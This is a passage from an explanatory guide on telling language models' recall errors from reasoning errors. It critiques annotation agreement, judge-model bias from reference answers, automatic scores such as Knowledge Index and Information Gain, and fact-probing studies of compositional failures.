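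When a trace contains an error but reaches the correct answer, the labeller should instead ask whether the argument for the answer still holds. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 such traces. In eight, the model either corrected the error or abandoned the line of thought that contained it. In seven, the error concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a slip in calculation or algebra that didn't affect the result. Only two had no valid argument for the answer. One of these answered a question about which property of a violin changes when a mute is fitted, and in which direction. The model argued that an amplitude falls, but the question was about a resonance frequency, which also falls.

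### The visible error and the original one

Readers can also blame the wrong step because an error may become noticeable only later. Suppose a trace wrongly states that Mozart was born in 1776 and later correctly states that he was 35 when *The Magic Flute* opened in 1791. Someone who checks each step only against the earlier ones will accept the birth year and object to the age, because someone born in 1776 would have been about 15.

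Looking up the birth year solves the problem here. It is harder when the early step is a judgement that no reference work can settle, such as a doctor's choice of which diagnosis to pursue. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, propose a method for such cases, called PRO, in which a judge model does the following:

1. It checks whether the earlier steps support each step, and whether each step is a sound basis for the next one.
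2. Where the two checks disagree, it splits the steps more finely and checks again.
3. It picks up to five steps that could be the origin of the problem.
4. It rewrites each of these and checks whether the inconsistency disappears.
5. It names the most likely origin, using the results of the rewrites.

The table compares PRO with a method that only checks forwards. The ranges cover four judge models of 32 billion parameters or more. The school mathematics traces contain the models' own mistakes, while Wang and colleagues made the medical set by corrupting existing traces.

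| Traces | Measure | Forward checking | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Faulty traces with the exact first error found | 68–80% | 68–81% |
| Medicine | Faulty traces with the exact first error found | 12–34% | 27–42% |
| Medicine | Correct traces accepted as correct | 59–88% | 49–87% |

PRO makes hardly any difference in school mathematics. In medicine it finds more of the original errors, but it still misses most of them and raises more false alarms, so it is not reliable enough to label medical traces without a person. The rewriting step is still useful for human readers. When a contradiction appears, they can try correcting each of the steps involved and see which correction removes it without contradicting a source.

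### How well people agree

Human labels are less certain than they may look in a results table. Before their main study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators independently label the same 18 physics traces. The figures below are the share of cases in which two annotators gave the same label.

| Judgement | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 0.930 |
| Does the trace contain an error? | 0.859 |
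| Which step is the first error? (within one step) | 0.643 |
| Which step is the first error? (exact) | 0.434 |

The annotators usually agreed that something was wrong, but more often than not they disagreed about where. This is a serious problem for telling recall errors from reasoning errors, because the type of error often depends on which step is picked. In the first opera trace, a reader who picks claim 3 will report a recall error, while one who picks claim 5a will probably report a reasoning error.

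Annotators in the pilot study also labelled the type of error. Two of the available categories received 74.5% of the labels, and Yeadon and colleagues dropped the question from the main study. They also dropped a rating of the trace's coherence, because 92.2% of the ratings were the same. Physics mistakes may really be mostly of two kinds, so the error labels don't prove that people can't classify errors. But they do mean that a study reporting error types should show that its annotators can agree on them.

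Agreement depends heavily on the material. It was almost perfect on Tyen and colleagues' puzzles, but in REVEAL alpha was only 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences. Jacovi and colleagues had five annotators label each answer, yet set aside 18% of the answers because fewer than three annotators agreed on some step. Zhao and colleagues report over 95% agreement on the position of errors and over 85% on their type. Some of their traces come from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. However, they measured agreement on 200 traces drawn from those on which two judge models had already agreed, and these were probably easier to label.

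Some of the disagreement comes from gaps in the instructions. Of the inferences that REVEAL's annotators disagreed on, 42% involved a calculation or a unit, 31% an unclear reference and 29% an invalid inference in an earlier step, and one case could have several causes. Labelling arithmetic separately, replacing pronouns with names and setting a rule for errors carried over from earlier steps should help with all three.

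Disputes in the physics pilot were mainly about exploratory reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues decided that trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is. They also decided not to count a plausible claim as false merely because it lacks a proof.

At least two people should label a sample of the traces independently. The study should report their agreement separately for whether a trace contains an error, where the error is and what type it is, because readers can agree often on the first question and rarely on the location or type. If two readers disagree about the type in a third of the traces, a finding that 55% of a model's errors are recall errors means very little.

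### Keeping the reference answer out of sight

Human labelling is slow, so many studies use judge models. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight judge models whether each physics trace contained an error, first without the correct answer and then with it. When the judges had the correct answer, the share of faulty traces with wrong answers that they caught rose by 30 percentage points. For traces that reached the correct answer through a faulty argument, the share fell by 8 points, a change that could be due to chance.

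This suggests that the judges were largely comparing answers instead of checking the reasoning. To test this directly, the researchers kept the traces the same and gave seven of the judges false reference answers:

- When the false reference matched a trace's own wrong answer, the judges flagged 66 points fewer of the faulty traces than they did with the true reference, and 39 points fewer than they did with no reference at all.
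- When the false reference contradicted a sound trace's correct answer, they flagged 58 points more of the sound traces. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than the conclusion.

When given a false reference answer, the judges often missed errors they could otherwise find. In 177 cases, a judge found the exact first error when it had no reference answer. When given the matching false answer, the judge marked the trace as error-free in 98 of those cases, compared with two when given the true answer.

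The invented errors are the bigger danger for a study of recall and reasoning because a faulty answer key can produce them. Yeadon and colleagues judged the reference answer wrong or physically defective in 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely.

The judge should first label the steps without seeing the reference answer, and save those labels. If the trace's answer is wrong, it is then worth showing the judge a checked answer and allowing revisions. In the physics study, judges named the exact first error in 26% of faulty traces without the answer, 38% with it, and 42% when they saw it after committing to a verdict. If the trace's answer is correct, the original labels should stand, because seeing the answer led judges to withdraw some valid objections. Yeadon and colleagues tested only models as judges, but the same order is a sensible precaution for human readers.

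Even the best of these figures is well below half, so a person should check where the error is in any trace that matters to the conclusion. Both that person and the judge will need sources for the individual facts. In a question as short as the opera one, the two birth years reveal the answer, but in a longer chain a reader can check each fact without knowing the correct final answer.

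## Scoring facts and inferences automatically

One person can read the traces behind a few hundred failures, but not those of a dozen models on thousands of questions, so comparisons on that scale need automatic scores. Usually one score covers the facts in a trace and another covers the progress its steps make towards the answer. Both are averaged over many traces, which hides much of what a labeller would notice.

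### The Knowledge Index and Information Gain

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* proposes one such pair of scores. The Knowledge Index covers the facts:

1. A language model extracts the factual claim from each step. If the step has no medical knowledge in it, the prompt returns "None".
2. A search finds related passages in medical textbooks.
3. A judge model compares the claim with the passages and marks it true (1) or false (0).
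4. The Knowledge Index is the average of the marks.

For *m* claims with marks *v₁* to *vₘ*, that is

KI = (*v₁* + *v₂* + … + *vₘ*) / *m*.

Information Gain ignores whether a step is true. It measures how much the step helps a language model predict the correct answer, using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. For an answer of one token, perplexity is 1 divided by the token's probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a perplexity of 2, and certainty gives 1. (For longer answers, the calculation uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities.)

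Let *P₀* be the perplexity of the correct answer before the first step and *Pᵢ* its perplexity after step *i*. The gain of step *i* is *Pᵢ₋₁* − *Pᵢ*, and a trace of *n* steps scores the average:

InfoGain = [(*P₀* − *P₁*) + (*P₁* − *P₂*) + … + (*Pₙ₋₁* − *Pₙ*)] / *n*.

The table applies this to the two opera traces, with invented perplexities for the correct answer, "yes". One trace gives Mozart's birth year as 1776, and the other has the right years but compares them wrongly.

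| After step | Perplexity, false birth year | Gain | Perplexity, false comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Question only | 2.00 | – | 2.00 | – |
| 1. Mozart's opera | 1.60 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 2. Beethoven's opera | 1.25 | 0.35 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| 3. Mozart's birth year | 2.00 | −0.75 | 1.11 | 0.14 |
| 4. Beethoven's birth year | 4.00 | −2.00 | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| 5. Comparison and answer | 5.00 | −1.00 | 5.00 | −3.95 |
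| **Average gain** | | **−0.60** | | **−0.60** |

Steps 1 to 4 each state a fact. Three of the four are true in the trace with the false birth year, so its Knowledge Index is 0.75. The other trace scores 1. The Knowledge Index separates the two errors here, but it doesn't show whether a false fact changes the answer. It would also be 0.75 with 1757, which is false but leaves the answer the same.

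Information Gain is the same for both traces. The gains for individual steps are more informative, but they can also mislead. In the trace with the false birth year, the largest fall comes at step 4, even though that step is true, because Mozart's false year counts decisively against "yes" only once it can be compared with Beethoven's. A negative gain shows that the trace is moving away from the right answer, but the step itself may be true.

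### What the average leaves out

The equal scores are not a coincidence. In the sum of gains, every perplexity between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they all cancel:

InfoGain = (*P₀* − *Pₙ*) / *n*.

The score depends only on a trace's starting perplexity, ending perplexity and number of steps, so two traces that match on all three get the same score, whatever happens in between.

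The length of the trace affects Information Gain just as much. If a correct trace lowers the perplexity from 2.00 to 1.05 in five steps, its Information Gain is 0.19. If the model then adds five steps that repeat earlier ones and leave the perplexity unchanged, the score halves to 0.095, although the facts, the argument and the answer are the same.

This affects one of the main findings of *Knowledge or Reasoning?*. Its abstract reports that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example solutions, raised accuracy but often lowered reasoning quality, reducing Information Gain by 38.9% on average. The main text gives the drop as 37.1%. Information Gain fell from 0.39 to 0.22 in medicine and from 0.13 to 0.09 in mathematics.

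Longer traces could produce all of this. If the total fall in perplexity stayed the same, 77% more steps would lower the medical score from 0.39 to 0.22, and 44% more would account for the drop in mathematics. The paper notes that fine-tuned models add redundant steps. The rise in accuracy also fits longer traces better than worse reasoning, but it isn't conclusive, because fine-tuning may also have changed the starting perplexity. Elsewhere the paper calls the drop a loss of "reasoning efficiency", which is a better description. Anyone using the score should report the total gain, *P₀* − *Pₙ*, and the number of steps separately.

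The study finds that reinforcement learning raised Information Gain and removed irrelevant knowledge from the traces. Removing irrelevant steps raises the average Information Gain even if the remaining argument is no better, so the increase may not reflect better reasoning.

### A correlation based on four models

Averaged over the study's medical benchmarks, the Knowledge Index and accuracy have a correlation of 0.998, which seems to show that medical performance depends almost entirely on knowing the facts.

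But the correlation is based on only four model variants, all with 7 billion parameters. Two come from an ordinary Qwen model and two from a Qwen model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. In each pair, one variant had only supervised fine-tuning and the other also had reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen | 63.4 | 64.2 |
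| Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces | 56.5 | 54.3 |

The table gives the Knowledge Index as a percentage. The four values form two clusters, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between the two starting models. Anything else that differs between those models would correlate with accuracy almost as well. Within the DeepSeek-R1 pair, reinforcement learning slightly improved general performance while the Knowledge Index fell by 2.2 points, contrary to the correlation.

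With four data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The average figure does, but on PubMedQA, one of the individual benchmarks, neither score's correlation with accuracy does (0.897 and 0.465). The result is therefore only weak evidence that facts matter most in medicine.

### Whether gains can find a wrong step

Because the average hides so much, it makes sense to look at each step's gain instead. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024) had already tested an earlier version of Information Gain this way in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*. They trained a separate "supervisor" model to predict the correct answer from a partial trace, then measured how much each step changed the answer's log probability.

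The logarithm is an improvement. If a step doubles the probability of a one-token answer from 0.01 to 0.02, its perplexity falls by 50, from 100 to 50. Doubling the probability from 0.5 to 1 lowers the perplexity by only 1. An average of raw perplexity changes can therefore depend on a few questions whose answers looked very unlikely at the start. With logarithms, both doublings count the same. (The logarithmic gains still cancel when added up, so the average has the same blind spot.)

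In one of their tests, Llama-3-8B had to calculate 3*x*, then 2*y*, then their sum, for whole numbers below 100,000.

| Step | Accuracy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3*x* | 80% | 0.67 |
| 2*y* | 98% | 0.24 |
| 3*x* + 2*y* | 42% | 0.027 |

The gain correctly identifies the sum as the weak point, but its size doesn't show how reliable a step is. The gain is much higher for 3*x* than for 2*y*, even though the model got 2*y* right more often.

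The method assumes that a wrong step adds no information about the correct answer. Ton and colleagues checked this on PRM800K, a collection of solutions to competition mathematics problems by a version of GPT-4, in which people had labelled every step. The average gain was 0.168 for correct steps, 0.058 for wrong steps and −0.011 for steps labelled neutral. Wrong steps gained less than correct ones, as expected, but on average they still made the right answer slightly easier to predict.

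On a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, the method flagged 84% of the wrong steps and 37% of the correct ones. In traces where one step in ten is wrong, only about a fifth of the steps flagged at these rates would be wrong.

All these calculations need the correct answer. Without it, we can still measure how certain the model becomes of some answer, but Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* that this certainty can grow without progress towards the right answer. For example, in the trace with Mozart's false birth year, each later step could make the model more certain of "no".

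In additional tests of 16 open models on four benchmarks, growing certainty was not a reliable sign of progress in models trained only to predict text. Further training generally strengthened the link between certainty and progress, but the link could weaken when the tasks were too hard for the model. Growing certainty is therefore a poor way to diagnose a small model's failures on hard questions.

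### Comparing a trace with a list of facts

Neither the Knowledge Index nor Information Gain can show that a particular fact is missing, because that requires a list of the facts a good answer would use. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025) made such lists for MMLU, the 57-subject exam, in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*. They showed four large models each question with its answer and had them write down the facts needed to reach it. They then grouped statements with similar meanings and kept one from each group, which left 112,780 reference facts for 14,043 questions, or about eight per question.

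An evaluator model goes through a question's list and marks each fact as used correctly, used incorrectly or not used. If *C*, *I* and *U* are the numbers of facts with each mark, the two scores are

knowledge precision = *C* / (*C* + *I*)

knowledge recall = *C* / (*C* + *I* + *U*).

An opera trace that gives three of the four facts correctly and omits Beethoven's birth year has a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/4. The trace with Mozart's false birth year scores 3/4 on both, although it leaves nothing out. Hwang and colleagues interpret low recall as a failure to bring up relevant knowledge, but under their formula recall also falls when a model uses a fact incorrectly. Reporting the share of unused facts, *U* / (*C* + *I* + *U*), separately is clearer.

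The table shows some of their results, split by whether the final answer was right.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision, right answers | Precision, wrong answers | Recall, right answers | Recall, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.6% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.1% | 99.3% | 85.2% | 92.1% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.1% | 99.5% | 87.9% | 92.8% | 85.7% |
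| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.0% | 98.2% | 60.9% | 75.8% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 86.7% | 99.5% | 84.9% | 90.2% | 82.6% |

In every row, wrong answers come with more misused facts than correct ones. This suggests that factual errors contribute to the failures, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the evaluation prompt includes the correct answer. Like the judges in Yeadon and colleagues' study, the evaluator may therefore have found some errors that weren't there.

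Hwang and colleagues also report that their evaluator, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, closely matches GPT-4o, with F1 scores of about 95 and 96 out of 100. This result makes the evaluator a cheap substitute for GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that either model's judgments match people's.

The scores in the two DeepSeek rows, which are for Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, are harder to interpret. These models write a long passage of thinking and then a short explanation, and the evaluator scored only the explanation. A fact that the 7-billion-parameter model recalled while thinking but didn't repeat in the explanation counts as unused. The researchers also left out 7.5% of that model's answers because they were too long. Its low scores may partly reflect how it presents its answers.

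The ordinary Qwen2.5 models allow a cleaner comparison of sizes. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy by 9 points. On wrong answers, precision rose by only 2.7 points and recall by 1.2, so the two models' failures look similar on these measures. The difference would probably be bigger if facts were the main problem for the smaller model but not for the larger one.

In that comparison, the larger model's wrong answers come from a different and probably harder set of questions, which may lower its scores. Even without this problem, two model sizes from one family would be too few to decide whether smaller models fail mainly on facts.

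### What is on the list

The scores depend on the accuracy of the reference facts. When GPT-4o checked about 4,000 of them with a web search, it accepted 94.1%. Hwang and colleagues looked at 100 of the rejected facts and found that only 33 were false, which would put the overall error rate at about 2%. They didn't report checking the facts that GPT-4o accepted, so the true rate could be higher.

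In the paper's own example, a question about water dripping from a cone, the list of nine facts contains an error. It gives the derivative of the water's volume with respect to its height as (π/3)*r². The radius changes with the height, so the correct derivative is π*r², and an evaluator that follows the list could penalise a model for getting it right. Two other entries, the formula for the cone's volume and the rate of 3 cm³ per minute, are stated in the question, so getting them wrong isn't a recall error.

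The evaluator labels only the listed facts, so a model can make a false claim that isn't on the list without losing precision. The large models also wrote the lists to lead to MMLU's reference answers, so a wrong reference answer can produce a faulty list.

Even so, the scores can help find reasoning errors. When asked what a common nuclear fission reactor does, Llama-3.1-8B correctly used all seven listed facts, including that a reactor heats water and doesn't generate electricity directly. It then chose the wrong answer, "generates electricity directly", despite a precision and recall of 100%. So high recall doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and it isn't always necessary for one. A model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces used only three of the facts and chose the right answer, "heats water".

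### Checking facts with a web search

A web search can check claims that aren't on any list. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) extracts concrete facts from a trace and uses Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model with access to a search engine, to check each one. The extraction prompt allows only complete sentences that make sense on their own, such as "Neil Armstrong was born on August 5, 1930." It rules out "The year is 2001" because nobody can check that without knowing what it refers to. The prompt also excludes plans and interpretations of the question.

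ReasonDiag, a system described by Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, checks both facts and inferences:

1. It splits the trace into sentences and keeps those that make a checkable claim.
2. It links each of these to the earlier sentences it depends on.
3. It searches the web for evidence for or against each claim.
4. It translates each step and its premises into formal logic, and a program called Z3 checks whether the step follows.

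In their example, the question is how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts it from 2025. The search can detect that the year is wrong (Hubble was launched in 1990), while the logic check tests only whether the subtraction follows from the year as written.

The table compares the method with GPT-5, a large OpenAI model that was asked only whether each sentence contained an error. The figures are averages over 13 long traces, with 1,171 checkable sentences in total that people had labelled.

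| Method | Faulty sentences caught | Flagged sentences that were faulty |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 80.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 with a simple prompt | 65.8% | 43.2% |

ReasonDiag found more of the errors, but about seven in ten of its flags were false alarms. This is partly deliberate, because ReasonDiag reports a factual error when its search finds conflicting evidence or none, and leaves the user to check it. Like the unsupported steps in REVEAL, such claims are better counted as "unverified". The same applies when a textbook search fails to retrieve the right passage.

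False alarms also spread to sentences that depend on the one wrongly flagged. One trace stated, correctly, that any sum of consecutive whole numbers is the difference of two triangular numbers (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). For example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 = 21 − 6. The search found a similar but different claim and treated it as a refutation. ReasonDiag then flagged a run of 18 sentences, most of which depended on the first. Propagated flags made up 44.5% of its false alarms. They are easier to handle than scattered ones, since a user can dismiss the whole run by checking one sentence.

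The logic check can misclassify a recall error as a logical error, because Z3 flags any step that relies on something outside its premises. If an opera trace compared the two composers without giving Beethoven's birth year, ReasonDiag would report a logical error, although the trace had left out a fact. The published test measured only whether ReasonDiag found faulty sentences, so it gives little evidence of how often ReasonDiag identifies the type of error correctly.

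### Errors that each score misses

The table shows how the scores respond to four kinds of problem, assuming that the judge models and searches work as intended.

| Problem | Knowledge Index | Information Gain | Knowledge precision and recall | ReasonDiag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A needed fact is missing | Missed | Not identified | Lower recall, if listed | Flagged as a logical error |
| A fact is true but irrelevant | Counts in the trace's favour | Gain near zero | No effect, unless listed | Missed |
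| A false fact supports the right answer | Caught | Positive gain | Caught, if listed | Caught |
| A conclusion doesn't follow from true facts | Missed | Often a negative gain | Missed | Caught |

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* gives medical examples of a true fact that doesn't help and a false one that does. In the opera question, "Beethoven was born in 1790" would be false but helpful, because it makes "yes" more likely. Irrelevant true facts can also mask a false one by raising the score. If the trace with Mozart's false birth year added six true statements about Vienna, its Knowledge Index would rise from 0.75 to 0.9.

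High step scores don't rule out a wrong answer. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) applied an automatic check to 50 solutions to school mathematics problems. In six, every step passed but the final answer was wrong. The check tested whether the calculations were consistent, so it couldn't detect a problem set up incorrectly or the wrong number copied as the answer.

Keeping each claim's score as well as the average is useful because different patterns of error can produce the same average. With ten claims per trace, a Knowledge Index of 0.95 could mean that half of the traces contain one false claim each, or that every claim is false in 5% of the traces. Recall errors could affect up to half of the answers in the first case, but at most 5% in the second.

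## Asking for each fact on its own

A score can show that a trace gives Mozart's birth year as 1776, but not whether the model would get the year right if asked for it directly. Researchers can test this by asking for the year in a separate question, outside the original problem. If the model answers 1756 every time, the error in the trace wasn't a failure to store the fact. If it never answers 1756, the fact may be missing.

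The procedure for each problem is as follows:

1. List every fact the answer needs, including any that the trace left out.
2. Write at least two questions for each fact, in different words but in the direction the trace needs. To get from *Fidelio* to Beethoven, ask "Who composed *Fidelio*?", not "Which opera did Beethoven compose?"
3. Ask each question several times without answer options, always in a new conversation so that one answer can't influence the next.
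4. Ask the full question several times, and let the model write out its steps.
5. Compare the two sets of answers, using a threshold chosen in advance, such as more than half correct.

### What the four outcomes mean

| Separate facts | Full answer | Most likely explanation | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All known | Right | The model recalled the facts and joined them | A lucky guess |
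| All known | Wrong | A reasoning error | The trace misstated a fact that the model knows |
| At least one unknown | Wrong | A recall error | A reasoning error as well, or instead |
| At least one unknown | Right | A guess or a shortcut | The false fact wasn't load-bearing, or the fact question was too strict |

Asking for each fact separately is not enough to tell whether a wrong answer came from a recall error or a reasoning error. If the model knows all the facts, someone still has to check whether the trace states them correctly. If the model doesn't know a fact, its reasoning remains untested until it is given that fact.

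*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for three of the outcomes. Its questions chain two to four facts, and the models answered them without writing out any steps.

| Outcome | GPT-J-6B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All facts right, full answer right | 408 | 1,214 |
| All facts right, full answer wrong | 842 | 1,294 |
| At least one fact wrong, full answer wrong | 1,627 | 920 |

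In 58% of its failures, Llama3-8B recalled all the facts when asked for each one separately. GPT-J-6B, a model from 2021, did so in only 34%. The two models are close in size, so parameter count alone doesn't determine which kind of failure is more common.

### Estimating how well a model joins facts

The same comparison can estimate how many errors across a set of questions come from missing facts and how many from failing to join them. For example, say each question needs two facts and the model knows 80% of the facts. If knowing one fact is independent of knowing the other, the model knows both for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions, and it would get 64% right if it always joined them correctly. If it gets 50% right, it joins the facts successfully in 0.50/0.64 = 78% of the cases where it knows both. Missing facts then account for 36 points of the 50-point shortfall, and failed joining accounts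 for 14.

This assumes that the model never gets a question right without both facts. More generally, if *K* is the share of questions for which it knows all the facts, *J* is its success rate on those questions and *G* its success rate on the others, then

accuracy = *K* × *J* + (1 − *K*) × *G*.

The table shows how much the estimate of *J* depends on the assumptions, with accuracy fixed at 50% and 80% of the facts known.

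| Assumption | *K* | *G* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent gaps, no guessing | 64% | 0% | 78% |
| Both facts of a question always known or unknown together | 80% | 0% | 63% |
| Never more than one fact missing per question | 60% | 0% | 83% |
| Independent gaps, yes-or-no questions | 64% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the model does no better than a coin toss even when it recalls both facts. It is therefore best to use open questions and count *K* directly instead of multiplying averages. The questions with a missing fact give an estimate of *G*.

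### The compositionality gap

This comparison goes back to 2022, when Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-fact questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge. They called the shortfall the "compositionality gap". *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines it as the proportion of examples for which a model gets both single steps right but the combination wrong, and finds it in newer models too, on tasks such as finding the birth year of a book's author.

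A reported gap needs to state which questions the percentage is out of. In the Llama3-8B results above, the model knew all the facts but still answered wrongly on 38% of all questions, or 52% of the questions for which it knew all the facts. The second figure better measures how often the model fails to join facts, because the first also falls when a model knows fewer facts.

A bigger problem is that one correct answer doesn't show that a model knows a fact reliably. Suppose a model recalls each of two facts correctly 70% of the time and always joins them correctly. Even after it passes both fact questions, it will fail the full question 51% of the time, because it has to recall both facts again. A single check would count all of these failures as failures to join the facts.

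*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks to separate recall errors from reasoning errors. The model must answer correctly and consistently when asked about each fact in several wordings, and it must correctly answer each sub-question on its own. A wrong full answer counts as a failure to combine the facts only if the model passes both checks. The paper's 390 questions ask models to order historical events or place them in a period. The wording check removed 15–44% of the cases that had passed the sub-question check. Without it, the failure rate among the remaining cases would have been 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher, depending on the model.

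Three models scored almost the same on the fact questions (88–90%) but differed widely when they had to say which of two events came first. Qwen3-8B failed in none of 17 cases, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3, which was trained on written reasoning traces, in 9 of 19, about what guessing would give. The samples are small, but the difference between Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3 is too large to plausibly be chance. The researchers reviewed 251 such failures across all models and question types and found that 28% were scoring or formatting problems in which the reasoning was largely correct.

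A model can also fail fact questions because it handles the prompt's instructions badly, even if it knows the answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 14% on the fact questions before the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and 90% after it. Yu and colleagues attribute the low scores of models without this further training to missing knowledge, but the training probably did not teach Qwen2.5-7B most of those dates. The prompt required a fixed format and told models to answer "INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE" if uncertain, and the model probably handled these instructions badly before the further training. An investigator should try a plainer prompt with a few worked examples before recording a storage failure.

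### Questions that don't break down into single facts

Many real problems need explanations or procedures, not just names and dates. *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to such problems with a dataset called DepthQA. The dataset began with 91 complex questions in mathematics and science, such as why one kind of neural network trains faster than another. GPT-4 Turbo, a large OpenAI model, broke these into 359 questions about procedures, and those into 1,121 questions about facts and concepts. GPT-4 Turbo also graded every answer from 1 to 5.

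The *forward discrepancy* measures how much worse a model does on a complex question than on the simpler ones below it:

forward discrepancy = max(0, (average score on the simpler questions − score on the complex question) / 4).

If a model averages 4.5 on the simpler questions and scores 3 on the complex one, the discrepancy is 0.375. The *backward discrepancy* measures the opposite, how much better the model does on the complex questions than on a simpler one. Ko and colleagues averaged the first measure only over cases where the simpler questions averaged more than 4, and the backward discrepancy only over cases where the complex questions did.

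| Model | Forward discrepancy | Backward discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.176 | 0.134 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.157 | 0.088 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.134 | 0.079 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.093 | 0.075 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.053 | 0.044 |

Within each family, the smaller models have larger discrepancies in both directions, as Ko and colleagues conclude. But Llama 3 8B does better than Llama 2 70B, so the difference between generations outweighs a nearly ninefold difference in size.

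A model that answers the simpler questions but fails the complex one (a forward discrepancy) may lack a fact rather than reason badly. When people checked a sample, they found that the simpler questions fully covered the knowledge needed in only 83.5% of cases. A model can also answer the complex question but fail a simpler one (a backward discrepancy), because the "simpler" question can be the harder one. For example, Llama 3 70B could explain why a certain way of writing numbers matters in the theory of tangles, but couldn't describe how to construct a tangle from a given number. Explanations in words may be easier to memorise than procedures that have to work for any number.

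### Why two known facts may not combine

A model can answer that Dostoyevsky was a citizen of Russia and that Russia's capital is Moscow, yet fail to name the capital of Dostoyevsky's country of citizenship. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of such failures inside Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A model has to carry the intermediate result ("Russia") to the end of the question, where it produces the answer. In Llama3-8B, the researchers could detect the intermediate result there in 68% of successful cases, but in only 18% of cases where the model knew both facts but never managed to combine the second with any other fact. Copying the result to the end of the question corrected many of these failures.

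Training may explain why the second fact is hard to use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small model from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of them in two-step combinations. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in such combinations, but its accuracy stayed near chance if that fact had appeared only on its own.

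The researchers trace this to how the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation, divide the work. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers output it. For a two-step question, the lower layers find the intermediate result, and the upper layers must then look up a second fact, which they haven't learned to do for facts seen only in isolation. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar failure with questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" Even when the models correctly named the friend and gave the friend's birthday, they rarely answered the combined question for people left out of the combined examples used in training.

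All three studies concern answers without written steps. A model that writes "Dostoyevsky was a citizen of Russia" has the intermediate result in its text and then only has to answer an ordinary question about one fact. Written steps should therefore prevent many of these failures, and Yu and colleagues found that they do. Their standard prompt allowed up to four sentences of reasoning. When they let Qwen3-8B write at length, it corrected 23 of the 32 failures they followed up. So a wrong answer without written steps is weak evidence that the model would make a reasoning error when writing them out.

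### WikiProfile: stored, known or neither

To tell storage failures from access failures, Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, which has ten questions for each of its 2,150 facts:

- Two storage tests give the model the source passage up to just before the answer. In one it continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about what comes next.
- Four knowledge questions ask for the fact without the passage. Two are direct (where Oasis first played) and two are reversed (which band first played at the Boardwalk).
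- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the knowledge questions with answer options.

Each of the 13 models answered every question eight times, both with "thinking" (written steps before the answer) and without it. A fact counts as *encoded*, or stored, if more than half of the gradable answers are right on at least one storage test, without thinking. It counts as *known* if more than half are right on every one of the four knowledge questions. These definitions give five profiles:

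| Profile | Encoded? | Known? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage failure ("encoding failure") | No | No |
| Access failure ("recall failure") | Yes | No, even with thinking |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

The next table gives the share of facts in each profile, with GPT-5 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro for comparison.

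| Model | Storage failure | Access failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma3-4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | 35.3% | 32.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 0.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 0.3% |

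GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro store 95% and 98% of the facts, so most of their failures are access failures. In the two small Gemma models, storage failures account for 87% of the unknown facts at 1 billion parameters and 66% at 4 billion.

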